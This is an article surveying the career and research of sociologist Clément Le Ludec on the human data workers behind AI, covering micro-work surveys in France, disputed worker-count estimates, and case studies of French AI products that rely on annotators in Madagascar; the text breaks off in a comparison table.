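# Clément Le Ludec: career and research on the workers behind AI

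## Career and the study of data work

Clément Le Ludec is a French sociologist who studies data work, the human labour of generating, labelling, sorting and checking the data that artificial intelligence (AI) systems depend on. In 2024 he completed a doctorate at Institut Polytechnique de Paris, a group of engineering schools near Paris, with a thesis on the outsourcing of this labour from France to Madagascar. He has published nearly all his work jointly, mostly with members of DiPLab (Digital Platform Labor), a research group that the sociologists Antonio Casilli and Paola Tubaro founded. The group studies who does the routine work behind AI products, and on what terms.

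### Data work and its three uses

Most current AI uses machine learning, in which a program works out its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, as older software did. The examples often need labels. An engineer building a program to recognise dogs, for instance, may need thousands of photographs that someone has already marked "dog" or "other". Adding these labels is called annotation, and it can take many people. *Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025), an article that Le Ludec co-wrote, cites ImageNet, a collection of 14 million images that more than 50,000 people labelled by hand. Deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered networks, showed its power on ImageNet in 2012.

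Besides annotation, data work includes producing raw data (for instance, reading sentences aloud to train a voice assistant), checking a finished system's output, and doing by hand tasks that a company presents as automated. Micro-work is a narrower term for data work that clients split into short tasks and hand out through an online platform, usually paying per task.

Le Ludec and his co-authors sort data work by its purpose, using three categories that Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) introduced in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*: AI preparation, AI verification and AI impersonation. Tubaro and her colleagues based the categories on a survey of French micro-workers, interviews with workers and companies, and the platforms' own publicity.

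Preparation means producing the training data. In one such task, workers circled the tomatoes, carrots and other vegetables in pictures of salads. A teacher who did it in her spare time guessed it was for nutrition software. Another worker could make no sense of it: "I think everyone knows what a tomato is, I hope." Some clients tell workers much more than others about the purpose of a task.

Verification comes after the product is on the market. A transcriber the researchers interviewed in 2018 had worked for six months on the French version of a voice assistant. She listened to recordings, usually 3 to 15 seconds long, of users who did not know anyone was listening. She compared what she heard with the automatic transcript, corrected the mistakes and tagged any background sounds that might explain them.

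In impersonation, people do what the software supposedly does. The founders of Julie Desk, a French start-up with an email assistant that schedules meetings, answered every request themselves for eight months before they had an algorithm. They used those months to learn which patterns recurred and then had them coded, so impersonation need not be fraud. Cost can also be a motive. At the time of the 2020 paper, outlining the contents of a single image pixel by pixel cost a few dollars, compared with a cent or two for a simple category label. A start-up short of money could find it cheaper to pay people in a low-wage country and leave out the machine learning.

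These kinds of work overlap in practice. By the company's own account, Julie Desk's later software got about 80% of its work right, and human operators corrected the rest and approved every reply. Tubaro, Casilli and Coville count that approval as verification, but such corrections can also go back into the training data, which makes them preparation as well. The researchers conclude that AI will still need this labour when the technology matures. Their argument is most persuasive for verification, since companies will have to check new products as long as they keep releasing them, but this does not establish how many people will do the checking.

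### Platforms and outsourcing companies

A company that wants data work done rarely employs the workers itself. It can use a digital labour platform, a website that matches clients with individual workers and manages the tasks. The client posts a batch of tasks with a price, and people registered on the site take whatever tasks they can get, mostly working from home on their own computers. Amazon Mechanical Turk, which began as an internal tool for removing duplicates from Amazon's catalogue, pioneered this format in the mid-2000s, and the makers of ImageNet used it to recruit and pay their labellers. Formally, the worker and the client are two independent businesses making a one-off deal, and neither owes the other anything once the task is over.

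Alternatively, a client can hire an outsourcing company, often in another country. The company employs its own staff, gives them a desk, a computer and a supervisor, and is responsible to the client for the quality of the work. The workers have colleagues and steadier pay, but their contracts are with the outsourcing company and may be short because its orders from abroad fluctuate.

Tubaro and colleagues explain clients' choice with a distinction from economic sociology between arm's-length and embedded ties. Platforms create arm's-length ties, which form and end quickly and suit clients that need volume or face a sudden peak in demand. Embedded ties last longer, and the two sides come to trust each other and share information. Clients tend to prefer embedded ties when the data are confidential or when workers must understand a proprietary product to do the task.

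Many arrangements fall somewhere in between. Clickworker and Appen, two international platforms that started as self-service marketplaces, increasingly also hire, train and supervise groups of workers for particular projects. Other arrangements involve several intermediaries. One French worker checked whether a US company's voice assistant had understood its users. The company had turned to a Chinese platform, which advertised the job on a Japanese website and left the recruiting to a Spanish subcontractor, while a contractor in Italy managed the work day to day. Tubaro and colleagues call this layering "deep labour", by analogy with the layers of a deep neural network.

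### From policy work to a doctorate

Le Ludec worked in public policy before studying data work. According to Internet Policy Review's profile *Clément Le Ludec*, he was a policy officer at the French Digital Council, which advised the government on digital questions, and specialised in digital accessibility for people with disabilities.

By 2019 Le Ludec was writing with DiPLab. Casilli, who teaches at the engineering school Télécom Paris, said in an interview with Polytechnique Insights that the group's research began in 2016. In WageIndicator's *The myth of automation*, he says the group focuses more on how AI is developed, and the people behind that process, than on the new things AI can do. Its 2019 report, *Le Micro-travail en France*, covers micro-workers in France and the insecurity of their work. Le Ludec is the third of its seven authors, after Casilli and Tubaro. The group presented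 the results at a conference in Paris that June, and Casilli lists a talk that he and Tubaro gave two weeks later at a seminar of the trade union CFE-CGC at Orange, the French telecoms company.

In a 2018 interview, a Parisian start-up founder told the researchers that "Madagascar is the leader in French artificial intelligence". He was mocking competitors who sold human work as AI, and he had a commercial interest in doing so. But the researchers also found that many French tech companies were looking for data workers in low-income countries where people speak French, and between 2020 and 2022 they extended their fieldwork to Madagascar.

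Le Ludec was a doctoral researcher at Télécom Paris, part of Institut Polytechnique de Paris. According to Internet Policy Review, he studied how companies organise the outsourcing of data labelling, and how data workers in French-speaking countries work and live. When Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli published *The problem with annotation* in 2023, all three belonged to a team studying digital technology, organisations and society at the school's Interdisciplinary Institute for Innovation.

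Some of the money came from the HuSh project ("The HUman Supply cHain behind smart technologies"), which Casilli coordinated. The French National Research Agency (ANR) gave it 348,300 euros for 42 months from December 2019. According to ANR, the project planned to survey 2,000 small and medium-sized French firms at three points in time about their use of micro-work and AI, and to collect data from platforms. It also planned two sets of 40 to 50 interviews, one with company managers, union representatives and others in similar positions, and the other with micro-workers, platform operators and intermediaries in the countries where the work is sent.

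The project expanded over time. Working with the French public investment bank Bpifrance and the German economic institute ZEW, the team studied several thousand French and German firms and found that micro-work was more common among the French ones. For Madagascar alone, Tubaro and colleagues report interviews with 215 people. The trade union Force Ouvrière and the national research centre CNRS, among others, also backed the team, so the ANR grant did not fund all of this work.

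Le Ludec's doctoral topic closely fits two of HuSh's five objectives: mapping the channels through which companies send micro-tasks abroad, and linking platforms' business models to working conditions. His name is on two of the four publications that ANR lists for the project, though Casilli, the project's coordinator, does not mention a doctoral grant in his summary of it. Casilli credits HuSh with influencing regulation through audits of companies and hearings with French and European decision-makers, but he does not name a law or rule that changed as a result.

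The thesis, *Des humains derrière l'intelligence artificielle* ("Humans behind artificial intelligence"), followed in 2024. According to its subtitle, it studies the subcontracting of data work between France and Madagascar. The byline of an article that Mainstream Weekly reprinted lists his field as the sociology of digital technology.

Maxime Cornet, also of Télécom Paris, is the regular co-author whose subject is closest to Le Ludec's. The two have written at least five texts together since 2023, including one for general readers in the online magazine The Conversation. Tubaro works for the CNRS at the Centre of Research in Economics and Statistics, on the same campus. Juana Torres Cierpe, who co-wrote the 2025 article on France, Madagascar and Venezuela with the other four, was then at LaborIA, a laboratory on AI and work at the national computer science institute Inria.

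### Posts and projects since 2024

Le Ludec changed institutions for a time after his doctorate. The February 2025 version of *Where does AI come from?* lists him at CERSA, a research centre at Université Paris-Panthéon-Assas. By January 2026 he was back at Télécom Paris, according to the *Journal des anthropologues* call for papers *Les promesses laborieuses du numérique*, which doesn't give his job title. *Internet Policy Review* still lists him as a PhD researcher, which has been out of date since 2024.

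Some of his recent writing goes beyond data workers. In *Who Decides When Artificial Intelligence Works?*, Wirth, Le Ludec and colleagues (2025) draw on research at three sites of AI development to argue that AI systems are evaluated throughout production, with different methods at each stage of the supply chain. Public debate tends to treat evaluation as a single test that a model should pass before release. In a 2026 handbook chapter, he and seven co-authors return to data work and ask in what sense it is invisible.

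The call for papers is for an issue of Journal des anthropologues that he is editing with Cédric Lomba, a CNRS researcher, and Charlotte Vampo, an associate of another CNRS research centre. Its title means roughly "the laborious promises of digital technology", and the French adjective hints at both toil and employment. The editors object to describing digital services as immaterial, because this hides the infrastructure, organisations and human work that make them possible. They want empirical studies above all, including studies of subjects other than click workers and platforms.

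One of its three themes is how people produce and spread the promises. The editors list many possible sources, including states, international organisations, private schools, careers advisers and influencers. They also want to know how students, jobseekers and people changing careers interpret the promises.

Another theme is how workers and jobseekers experience the job market in the technology sector. The editors want to cover jobs at every level of the hierarchy, especially the middle, which researchers have studied less. They also ask about race, class and gender in an industry that presents itself as inclusive, and about how workers resist, through unions or on their own.

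The remaining theme is the data, natural resources and labour used to pursue the promises. It covers remote work, automatic checkouts, the digitisation of call centres, algorithmic management (software that assigns and monitors people's work) and data work. The editors point contributors to research on data workers in France and the Global South, including Le Ludec and Cornet's own, and invite articles on how class, race, gender and the colonial past shape inequalities at work.

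## Surveys of data workers in France and Madagascar

Much of what Le Ludec and his co-authors have published about micro-workers in France is based on one questionnaire. DiPLab ran it in 2018 on Foule Factory, a Paris-based platform that accepts only residents of France. The group used the answers in its 2019 report, in an estimate of how many people in France do micro-work, and in an article on women. Le Ludec and Cornet used a separate questionnaire for Madagascar.

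### Who does micro-work in France

Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues published the full results in *Micro-work in France* in May 2019 and a shorter Spanish version, *En la trastienda de la inteligencia artificial* ("In the back room of artificial intelligence"), that December. They had posted the questionnaire on Foule Factory as a paid task of 20 to 25 minutes and received 1,000 responses, 908 of them usable. They also held 92 interviews, 73 with micro-workers and the rest with platform founders and managers at client companies.

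Women made up 56% of the respondents. In the email announcing the report, *Yes but who are the persons who micro-work to make France's AI possible?* (2019), Casilli adds that 63% were between 25 and 44 and that 43.5% had at least a bachelor's degree. About 40% also had a regular job on a permanent contract, and most of those worked full time. But 22% lived below the poverty line, and 32% had a total household income under 1,500 euros a month.

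On average, respondents earned 21 euros a month from micro-work. Half of them spent less than three hours a week on it, while a minority put in 20 to 60 hours. Very rarely, someone made 2,000 euros in a month. The typical worker probably earned less than the average, since a few high earners raised it. Barraud de Lagerie, Gros and Sigalo Santos (2019), in *Emportés par la foule* ("Carried away by the crowd"), report a survey they ran on Foule Factory that summer. Two thirds of their 1,006 respondents earned under 5 euros a month, and only one in ten earned more than 10.

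Workers earned less per hour than the rates for single tasks would imply. Recording a few sentences in French took about a minute and paid 20 cents, and looking up someone's online profiles took 45 seconds and paid 15 cents. Both work out at 12 euros an hour, but only for a worker who could do such tasks without a break. In practice there were too few tasks, and people spent unpaid time finding them, working out the instructions and checking that the money had arrived. Some tasks also paid far less, and one young unemployed woman sometimes accepted work at 30 cents an hour.

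Money was the main reason for doing micro-work for 45% of respondents, and 86% ranked it among their top three. Freedom to choose their hours came next, at 29%. About half used the income for nothing in particular or kept it for unexpected expenses, but 20% of the women and 24% of the men spent it on basics such as rent or food. Casilli and colleagues conclude that a significant share of micro-workers depend on the platforms to make ends meet. Their data are stronger evidence of financial need than of dependence, because at these earnings micro-work can cover only a small part of most people's rent.

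### Three estimates of the number of micro-workers

Official labour surveys are a poor guide to how many people do micro-work, because they concentrate on people's main job and many micro-workers don't think of what they do as work. Platforms publish their own totals, but these count everyone who ever opened an account, usually worldwide, and a big number helps platforms attract clients. In *Counting ‘micro-workers’*, Tubaro, Le Ludec and Casilli (2020) used these totals to estimate the number of micro-workers in France. They covered seven platforms: Amazon Mechanical Turk, Microworkers, Clickworker, ClixSense, Appen, Foule Factory and Ferpection. They left out apps that send people to take photographs in shops, and two international platforms, Lionbridge and Pactera, for which they had no data.

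| Method | Foule Factory | France, seven platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Registered accounts | 50,000 | 266,126 |
| Monthly visitors to the workers' websites | 6,958 | 51,294 |
| Capture-recapture | 2,792 | about 15,000 (extrapolated) |

The largest estimate starts from the 11 million accounts that the seven platforms claimed worldwide. For most platforms, the researchers assumed that the French share of accounts equalled the French share of web visitors. Ferpection, for instance, had 28,064 visitors a month, 28.92% of them from France, so the researchers counted 14,460 of its 50,000 accounts as French. The total for all seven platforms was 319,096, and 41% of it came from ClixSense because it claimed 7 million accounts.

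Some people have accounts on several platforms. In the questionnaire, 16.6% of respondents used at least two of the seven, so the researchers cut the total by 16.6%, to 266,126. They also calculated an average of 1.27 platforms per person. Dividing by that instead would have given about 251,000, so the choice of correction makes little difference. A bigger problem is that the question covered the platforms people used, not all those they had signed up for. If people forgot old accounts, the figure still counts some of them more than once. It also includes everyone who registered and never came back.

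For the middle estimate, the researchers used SimilarWeb, a company that measures website audiences with data from internet providers and from people who install its browser add-on. They counted monthly visitors from France to the pages meant for workers between July and September 2018. This gave 61,504 visitors, or 51,294 after the same 16.6% cut. The method tends to miss people who log in less than once a month, and it can count visitors who never do a task. SimilarWeb also had no French figure for Mechanical Turk. Tubaro and colleagues argue that visits were too long for casual browsing, but visits averaged only five to eight minutes at Appen, Ferpection and Clickworker, which supplied more than half of the French visitors. Foule Factory's average was almost 27 minutes, but Barraud de Lagerie and colleagues point out that a few people who stay logged in all day could produce that average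 even if many others only glance at the site.

The smallest estimate uses capture-recapture, a technique from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a pond, a biologist marks and releases some, then checks how many in a second catch are marked. DiPLab had distributed its questionnaire in two waves for practical reasons, and could treat them as two catches. The first wave brought 505 valid responses and the second 492, with 89 people appearing in both. Since 18% of the second group had also been in the first, the first wave had presumably reached about 18% of everyone on the platform. The estimated total is therefore 505 × 492 / 89, or about 2,792 people. Foule Factory's managers had independently said that they could mobilise up to 3,000 people over two months.

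The formula assumes that nobody joins or leaves between the waves and that everyone is equally likely to take part. The first assumption was reasonable because the platform had closed its registrations, but the second was not, since some people do almost every task and others rarely log in. The most active workers tend to appear in both waves, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. A corrected formula multiplies N by 1 + Var(a)/E(a)², where a is a person's propensity to take part, Var(a) its variance and E(a) its average. The correction can be large. On Mechanical Turk, one team using the simple formula estimated 7,300 workers, while another that allowed for these differences estimated over 100,000. DiPLab could not estimate the variance from only two waves. Barraud de Lagerie and colleagues also noticed a bias in the other direction. The second questionnaire told people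 not to answer if they had already done so, which would have reduced the overlap and made the estimate too high.

To estimate the total for France, Tubaro and colleagues assumed that other platforms had the same share of active accounts as Foule Factory, which was 5.6% (2,792 of 50,000). This gives about 15,000 people, a number they call speculative. The 5.6% share may well be too high for platforms where anyone can sign up in a few steps, since Foule Factory removes inactive users and most likely has fewer dead accounts.

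### The dispute over 250,000 micro-workers

The first version of the estimates, in *How many people microwork in France?* (Le Ludec, Tubaro and Casilli, 2019), described the three groups as "very active", "routine" and "casual" workers. *Le Monde* then ran a headline saying France had more than 250,000 micro-workers. Barraud de Lagerie and colleagues replied in March 2019 that the great majority of them were not even potential workers, since most had opened an account and done nothing with it. They also objected to the "very active" label, because capture-recapture estimates the number of people present during the study, however often they log in.

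The critics' own survey supports their criticism. On 2 July 2018 they posted a five-minute questionnaire on Foule Factory. It paid 1.50 euros, making it one of the best-paid tasks on the site, and was often the only one available. They received 559 responses in the first week, but needed 64 days to reach 1,006. Only a third of respondents said they logged in several times a week or more, and nearly half worked a few minutes a month at most. The critics estimated that the platform had 1,000 to 3,000 active users in total. They thought 15,000 was a plausible total for occasional and frequent users across France, but warned that this figure, too, was extrapolated from one platform.

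The critics have the stronger argument on both points. In their 2020 article, Tubaro and colleagues do not cite the critique, but they call the largest group "registered" instead of "casual" and warn readers not to add the three figures or treat them as nested groups. They keep the label "very active" for the 15,000. They still think the number of accounts matters, because platforms advertise it to clients and can call on idle members when demand peaks. One of their interviewees, an administrative secretary, stopped soon after registering and resumed when the platform sent her a reminder. Nobody has measured how many others would do the same, so 260,000 is at most the number of people platforms could call on. An estimate between 15,000 and 50,000 is easier to defend for the number of people who did micro-work in a given month of 2018.

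### Paid tasks and housework

*Hidden inequalities*, which Le Ludec wrote with Tubaro, Coville and Casilli, was published in Internet Policy Review on 22 February 2022. It uses the same 908 responses, from 509 women and 399 men, and about 70 follow-up interviews to study how people fit micro-work into a day that may already include a job and household duties.

Women in the sample did about 150 minutes of housework and childcare a day, compared with 79 for men. The gap was smaller among people without children, at 86 minutes for women and 64 for men. Mothers of one or two children did 212 minutes and mothers of three or more did 279, while fathers did 115 regardless of how many children they had. The researchers call micro-work a "third shift" for women who already have a paid job and do most of the housework and childcare.

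Women and men spent about the same total time on micro-tasks each week, but women were more likely to log in every day (56%, compared with 44% of men). Mothers were less likely than fathers to work between 6 and 10 pm, when children are usually at home, and more likely to do tasks during office hours (71%, compared with 57%). In interviews, men often described long stretches of micro-work in the evening, while women described fitting tasks around other activities. A 50-year-old engineer raising three children alone earned 80 to 100 euros a month from micro-tasks, which she often did in front of the television after dinner and sometimes during her lunch break.

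The phrase "third shift" does not fit everyone in the sample. Only 61% of the women had a job outside the platforms, and the figures on when mothers log in do not separate those with jobs from those without. Some of the work done during office hours must come from mothers who are at home all day. Casilli and colleagues describe one who left her job at a bank to look after her son and now spends about eight hours a day on paid tasks.

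The researchers also asked whether micro-work could lead women to better jobs in technology. Respondents said whether they knew anyone in each of 48 occupations. Women and men knew people in a similar number of occupations overall, but women knew someone in an average of 1.72 of the eight technology jobs, compared with 2.65 for men. Only 7% of the women had studied engineering, compared with 34% of the men. Tubaro and colleagues infer that women are less able to turn the experience into a career. That is plausible, but they surveyed people only once, so they cannot show how often women or men make this move. Casilli and Tubaro returned to the subject without Le Ludec in *Temps, Genre et Micro-travail* (2024), a report on women's micro-work across Europe.

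### Data workers in Madagascar

The data workers surveyed in Madagascar were a very different group from those in France. Le Ludec and Cornet sent a questionnaire to 296 of them while interviewing people at ten local companies. In *How low-paid workers in Madagascar power French tech's AI ambitions* (The Conversation, 2023), they report that 68% of the workers were men, 87% were under 34 and 75% had at least some higher education. Those in the formal economy were generally permanent employees. Most earned between 96 and 126 euros a month, while their supervisors, who also tended to be Malagasy, earned eight to ten times as much. Le Ludec and Cornet add that permanent staff are still in a precarious position because Malagasy law protects them less than French law would, unions are weak and many workers do not know their rights.

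Most of the French respondents worked a few hours to supplement another income, whereas data work in Madagascar is typically a regular job. The French average of 21 euros a month and the Malagasy wage of around 100 euros are therefore not comparable as rates of pay. If the Malagasy employees worked 40 hours a week, they earned roughly 55 to 73 cents an hour.

Both groups are well educated, but the balance of men and women is reversed. In *Hidden inequalities*, Tubaro and colleagues cite a possible explanation from research on Mechanical Turk. Micro-work attracts more women where it is a side income, as in the United States, because women are more often at home or short of paid hours. It attracts more men where it is a main income, as in India. The Malagasy figures fit that pattern, although they come from a workforce employed largely by companies.

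However, the choice of platform can matter as much as the country. Men made up 74% of the French respondents in a study of Mechanical Turk, so the 56% share of women on Foule Factory cannot be generalized to all French micro-workers. A questionnaire posted as a paid task also reaches frequent users more easily than people who seldom log in, which probably raises the average hours and earnings. The sample is better suited to internal comparisons, such as between mothers and fathers, though these may also differ on other platforms.

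Le Ludec and Cornet do not explain in their article how they selected the 296 workers. Samples recruited through employers tend to miss people whom the company pays informally or calls in only for busy periods, and workers may be careful about what they say if their manager passed on the questionnaire. Missing informal workers could be a serious gap in Madagascar, because Le Ludec and Cornet found that formal companies there pass work to informal subcontractors when short of staff. A sample drawn mainly from the companies' own employees would make permanent contracts look more common than they are.

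## Two French AI products traced to workers in Madagascar

The questionnaires show who does data work and what they earn. To find out what the work is for, Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli traced two French products back to the people in Madagascar who label the data. One product is a canteen checkout that recognises the food on a tray, and the other alerts store staff to possible shoplifting. They published the study, *The problem with annotation. Human labour and outsourcing between France and Madagascar*, in *Big Data & Society* in July 2023.

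The researchers gave all the companies false names. Automatik developed the checkout for a catering company, CanteenCorp, and AIView sells the shoplifting system. Both start-ups send work to DataMada, an outsourcing company with about 100 employees in Antananarivo, the capital of Madagascar.

According to the abstract, the researchers interviewed 26 data workers and eight employees of French start-ups. They held the interviews remotely in 2021. They also studied the start-ups' websites and social media. Automatik let them read the channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, where its staff and the Malagasy annotators discuss their work.

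In the methods section, however, they count 28 data workers, 21 on one product and seven on the other. One sentence there swaps the start-ups' names, so it is unclear which product the 21 worked on. The other interviewees they list are five Automatik employees and the manager of a store that uses AIView. They quote nobody from AIView, which makes the shoplifting case more one-sided than the canteen case. Automatik introduced the researchers to DataMada. A start-up they do not name gave them money to pay interviewees, which they declare as a potential conflict of interest.

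### The canteen checkout

CanteenCorp has more than 13,000 employees and subsidiaries in 14 countries. It was testing terminals that identify the food on a diner's tray, work out the bill and take payment, with as little help from staff as possible.

Automatik's solution architects in Paris, who design the models and deal with the customer, first establish what the canteen needs. They then draft an annotation guide, with help from data scientists, that describes the labels and categories. DataMada's team leaders study the guide and train the annotators, who can also refer to a training document.

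The annotators receive unsorted photographs of trays. They use Automatik's own online software to outline each item of food and choose its label from a complex list. After an hour or two, the team leaders start checking the results. Some annotators become "experts" in one type of dish, such as starters or main courses, and handle the pictures that others find hard to interpret.

The first version of the guide always leaves something out. Annotators may wonder how to label free bread, for instance, or notice that an item has no label. They ask a team leader, who passes the question to Paris over Slack if nobody at DataMada can answer it. Automatik's staff then revise the guide and may ask the annotators to redo their work. When a batch is finished, DataMada checks the labels by hand and Automatik runs a technical audit.

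Diners and canteen staff make the final corrections. When the model cannot reliably identify a dish, the terminal offers the diner three options, and if that fails, an employee steps in. Annotation also continues after launch because canteens introduce new dishes, plates and cutlery. Automatik noticed that diners were putting their phones on their trays, and asked the annotators to mark the phones so that it could blur them to protect diners' privacy.

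Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli use this back-and-forth to question the usual division between modelling, done by engineers in France, and annotation, done by workers in Madagascar. They use the researcher Florian Jaton's term "problematisation" for the collective work of defining the problem a model should solve. Annotators contribute to this work when they point out that a label is missing or ambiguous. Diners also do annotation when they pick the right dish from three options. The Slack exchanges are good evidence that annotators influence the product, but Automatik's staff still draft the guide and decide which suggestions to accept.

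### Why Automatik chose an outsourcing company

Automatik's chief technology officer considered Amazon Mechanical Turk but soon rejected it, calling the quality of its annotations "rotten". He wanted annotators to develop expertise, and thought that strangers earning a little extra money would make too many mistakes. The chief executive valued annotators who knew the product well enough to suggest improvements to the tools. He described them as "almost-employees" whom Automatik could keep control over. The researchers point out that it could do this without giving them the pay, job security or benefits of its own staff.

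These are the opinions of two managers, and the article doesn't compare error rates between DataMada and a platform. The researchers suggest a likely explanation: an anonymous crowd may be good enough for a side project, while a commercial product that needs frequent updates requires a stable, trained team.

Local conditions also favour outsourcing companies. Tubaro and colleagues found that few people in Madagascar do platform work from home, because internet connections are expensive. Some Malagasy companies use platforms only for their annotation software. Workers in the two case studies who said they used "platforms" mostly meant software their employer provided.

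Annotation makes up only 1% to 5% of the cost of an AI project. Automatik's chief executive called it a low-value task that he did not want to keep revisiting once the system worked, and said that the variety of the pictures mattered more. The researchers argue that such low costs discourage companies from improving the process, so the quality of the data may suffer. The chief executive's view seems at odds with Automatik's reasons for rejecting Mechanical Turk, but perhaps the company cared much less about quality once the checkout worked.

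Annotation's share of project costs is small partly because Malagasy wages are so low, so wages could still influence the decision to outsource. If Automatik had to pay ten times as much for the same labour, annotation that now costs 5 euros out of every 100 could cost 50. But the company could double the annotators' wages and add no more than about 5% to the cost of a project.

The article does not make clear exactly what the annotators earn. The researchers estimate salaries at 50 dollars for a basic data worker and up to 200 for a manager, for a 40-hour week, and convert this to between 0.41 and 1.70 dollars an hour. These rates imply about 120 hours of work, which fits neither a weekly nor a monthly salary. If the salaries are monthly, they come to roughly 0.29 to 1.15 dollars an hour. On either calculation, basic workers earn far less than the average of 3.13 dollars an hour that the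 researchers cite for Mechanical Turk. Tubaro and colleagues add that data work pays about as much as other jobs in Madagascar's outsourcing sector.

### The shoplifting detector

AIView adds its software to stores' existing surveillance cameras. According to its website, an algorithm detects gestures associated with theft in real time, and staff receive an alert on their phones with a link to the video. The company launched in 2018 and had about 50 employees in 2022. On social media, it reported almost 5,000 cameras in more than 100 stores in France, Belgium, the UK and Australia.

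Before a store can use the system, AIView's technicians visit to see how the store operates. They also search its recordings for thefts, which they use to design the labels. The label is "theft" when the shoplifter is clearly visible and "suspicious" when they cannot be sure. They then install the system and give the annotators access to the video. AIView uses four annotation companies, three in Madagascar and one in Indonesia. The workers in Madagascar take a training course with examples of normal and suspicious gestures.

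Once the system is running, the workers receive clips of six to eight seconds. They label a clip "theft" if, for example, a customer puts a product in a personal bag. They have less than a minute to detect a theft and work in shifts that cover nights and weekends. One worker described labelling a clip as suspicious when a child broke a bottle, after which the supermarket's employees received an alert.

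Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli concluded that the workers were acting as remote security guards, watching the stores almost live, which they class as AI impersonation. They suspect that the algorithm only detected human figures and could not tell theft from ordinary shopping. Tubaro and colleagues later stated outright that workers on the outskirts of Antananarivo did the detection by hand.

The workers' accounts of the live clips, the time limit and the alerts are consistent with each other, which is strong evidence for their role. The evidence about the algorithm is weaker because the researchers inferred what it could do from the workers' descriptions, and they do not report examining the software or asking AIView's engineers about it.

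The workers also labelled recordings stored on a server (preparation) and checked one another's labels (verification). The researchers think AIView may have been automating at least part of the process. If so, the live work could have been a temporary stage, as it was at Julie Desk.

As in the canteen case, the labels kept changing. Workers had no label for shoppers hiding products in their clothes, and AIView created labels for such cases after the workers' managers reported them. Other clips were ambiguous, since a person slipping a rectangular object into a pocket could be stealing chocolate or putting away a phone. Managers at the annotation company spoke to AIView about every two weeks. When workers made mistakes, AIView's operations officer called them by video, showed them thefts and asked them to name the correct label.

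### Effects on store and canteen staff

Depending on the store, the alerts go to the manager, the cashiers or the security guards. A supermarket manager told the researchers that one came every minute from the first floor and every 30 seconds from the ground floor. At that rate, the store would get 180 an hour, far more than its staff could investigate. The manager had asked AIView to stop sending alerts about shopping bags because there were too many. Staff could confirm thefts, report problems with the detection and request recordings in a group chat. The manager expected cashiers to take over the alerts eventually, which would add surveillance to their job.

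Canteen employees have to check that diners have put their plates where the terminal can recognise them. Automatik's solution architect expected these employees to become "hospitality workers" who welcome diners and serve meals. Diners do some of the checkout work without pay.

The researchers set out to study how cashiers and security guards use the shoplifting system, but the only store employee they mention interviewing is the manager. For the canteens, they rely on the company that sells the terminal. They give no staffing figures from before and after the systems arrived. The two cases show how jobs may change, but they are weak evidence for the researchers' broader claim that AI relocates jobs instead of removing them.

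Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli conclude that the start-ups sell a production process, including the people who keep it going, rather than a finished algorithm. This describes AIView better than Automatik. If the researchers are right about AIView's software, the alerts would stop as soon as the workers stopped working. Automatik's canteen checkout could run without its annotators for a while, but it would get worse as the menu changed.

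The article ends with recommendations for regulation. The researchers want companies to document how they annotate their data, and they want client companies to take responsibility for their subcontractors.

### The wider fieldwork and the thesis

The AIView case shows that a company can sell work done largely by people as automatic detection, but one example cannot show how common this is. There is also no reason to think the two start-ups are typical of French AI companies. Both work with images, they share a contractor, and Automatik was unusually willing to let researchers in. The false names protect the interviewees, but they also prevent other researchers from asking the companies for their side or checking what has changed since 2021. For example, AIView may since have used its growing stock of labelled recordings to train a model that does more of the detection.

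The team's other fieldwork gives a better idea of what is typical in Madagascar. For *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Le Ludec and his co-authors interviewed 147 workers and managers in 2021 and 2022, at the ten companies where he and Cornet ran their survey. Most of the companies were small and local, and some were partly informal. They typically worked on large contracts for French start-ups, and had added data work to older services such as telephone support, remote sales and data entry.

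Workers at these companies often moved to other jobs at the same level, for instance from annotation to content moderation (checking whether posts break a website's rules), but rarely had a chance of promotion. The work was more varied than the two cases suggest. Tubaro and colleagues mention people who transcribed newspaper articles, entered data for online shops and updated maps for military use, which gave them access to sensitive data.

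The evidence from the ten companies makes it more likely that DataMada is a typical Malagasy supplier, at least in size and dependence on French clients, but it does not show that live impersonation is common.

Such suppliers are hard to count from the outside because some outsourcing companies describe their business only as "call centre services", and a worker who annotates data may have a contract as a customer service representative. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) identifies 17 firms that do annotation or content moderation on the continent. About half have their headquarters in Africa, in Kenya, Mauritius or South Africa, but none is based in Madagascar, where Le Ludec and his colleagues had already interviewed people at ten companies. Following a product from the client to its contractors, as they did with Automatik, can reveal small suppliers that an industry survey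 misses.

In the 2023 article, Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli left the annotators' working conditions and the postcolonial relationship between the French and Malagasy companies for later publications. Le Ludec studied working conditions for his 2024 thesis, according to Internet Policy Review, and his research went beyond these two products.

French start-ups also depend on companies further up the AI supply chain. According to the 2023 article, they customise ready-to-use models with open-source software and tools from large technology companies. In The Conversation, Le Ludec and Cornet add that the start-ups rely on Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft for hosting. A checkout "designed in Paris" may therefore run on American infrastructure and depend on workers in Madagascar.

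### Evaluation during production

People at every stage of the two supply chains judged whether the system was working. This fits a December 2025 article in the journal Digital Society, in which Assia Wirth, Le Ludec, Camille Girard-Chanudet and Cornet argue that evaluation continues throughout production.

People judge the canteen checkout by different standards. Team leaders check whether the labels follow the guide, while diners care whether they are charged for the right meal. Even if every label follows the guide, the terminal could still fail on a dish the canteen introduced the day before.

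A test of AIView's alerts would be harder to interpret because, if people do most of the detection, it would partly measure the workers' performance. The results could get worse if AIView hired less experienced people or gave each of them more stores to watch, even if nobody changed the software.

The store's feedback is also incomplete, because staff can report the false alarms they receive but may never learn of a theft that nobody flagged. If AIView removed the shopping-bag alerts as the manager asked, staff would have had fewer interruptions but no easy way to tell whether the system was missing more thefts.

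## Comparisons between countries and the argument about AI and jobs

Le Ludec and his co-authors have compared data work in Madagascar with data work in other countries in two publications. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 book chapter, covers Venezuela, Brazil, Madagascar and France. In their 2025 article in *New Political Economy*, Tubaro and colleagues leave out Brazil and focus on why the work takes different forms.

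### Workers in four countries

The chapter draws on fieldwork from 2018 to 2023. For France and Madagascar, the researchers used their earlier surveys. In Venezuela and Brazil, they recruited respondents on international platforms. They also interviewed 19 Venezuelans and 15 Brazilians, and followed more than 20 online groups of Brazilian data workers.

| | Venezuela | Brazil | Madagascar | France |
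|---|---|---|---|---|
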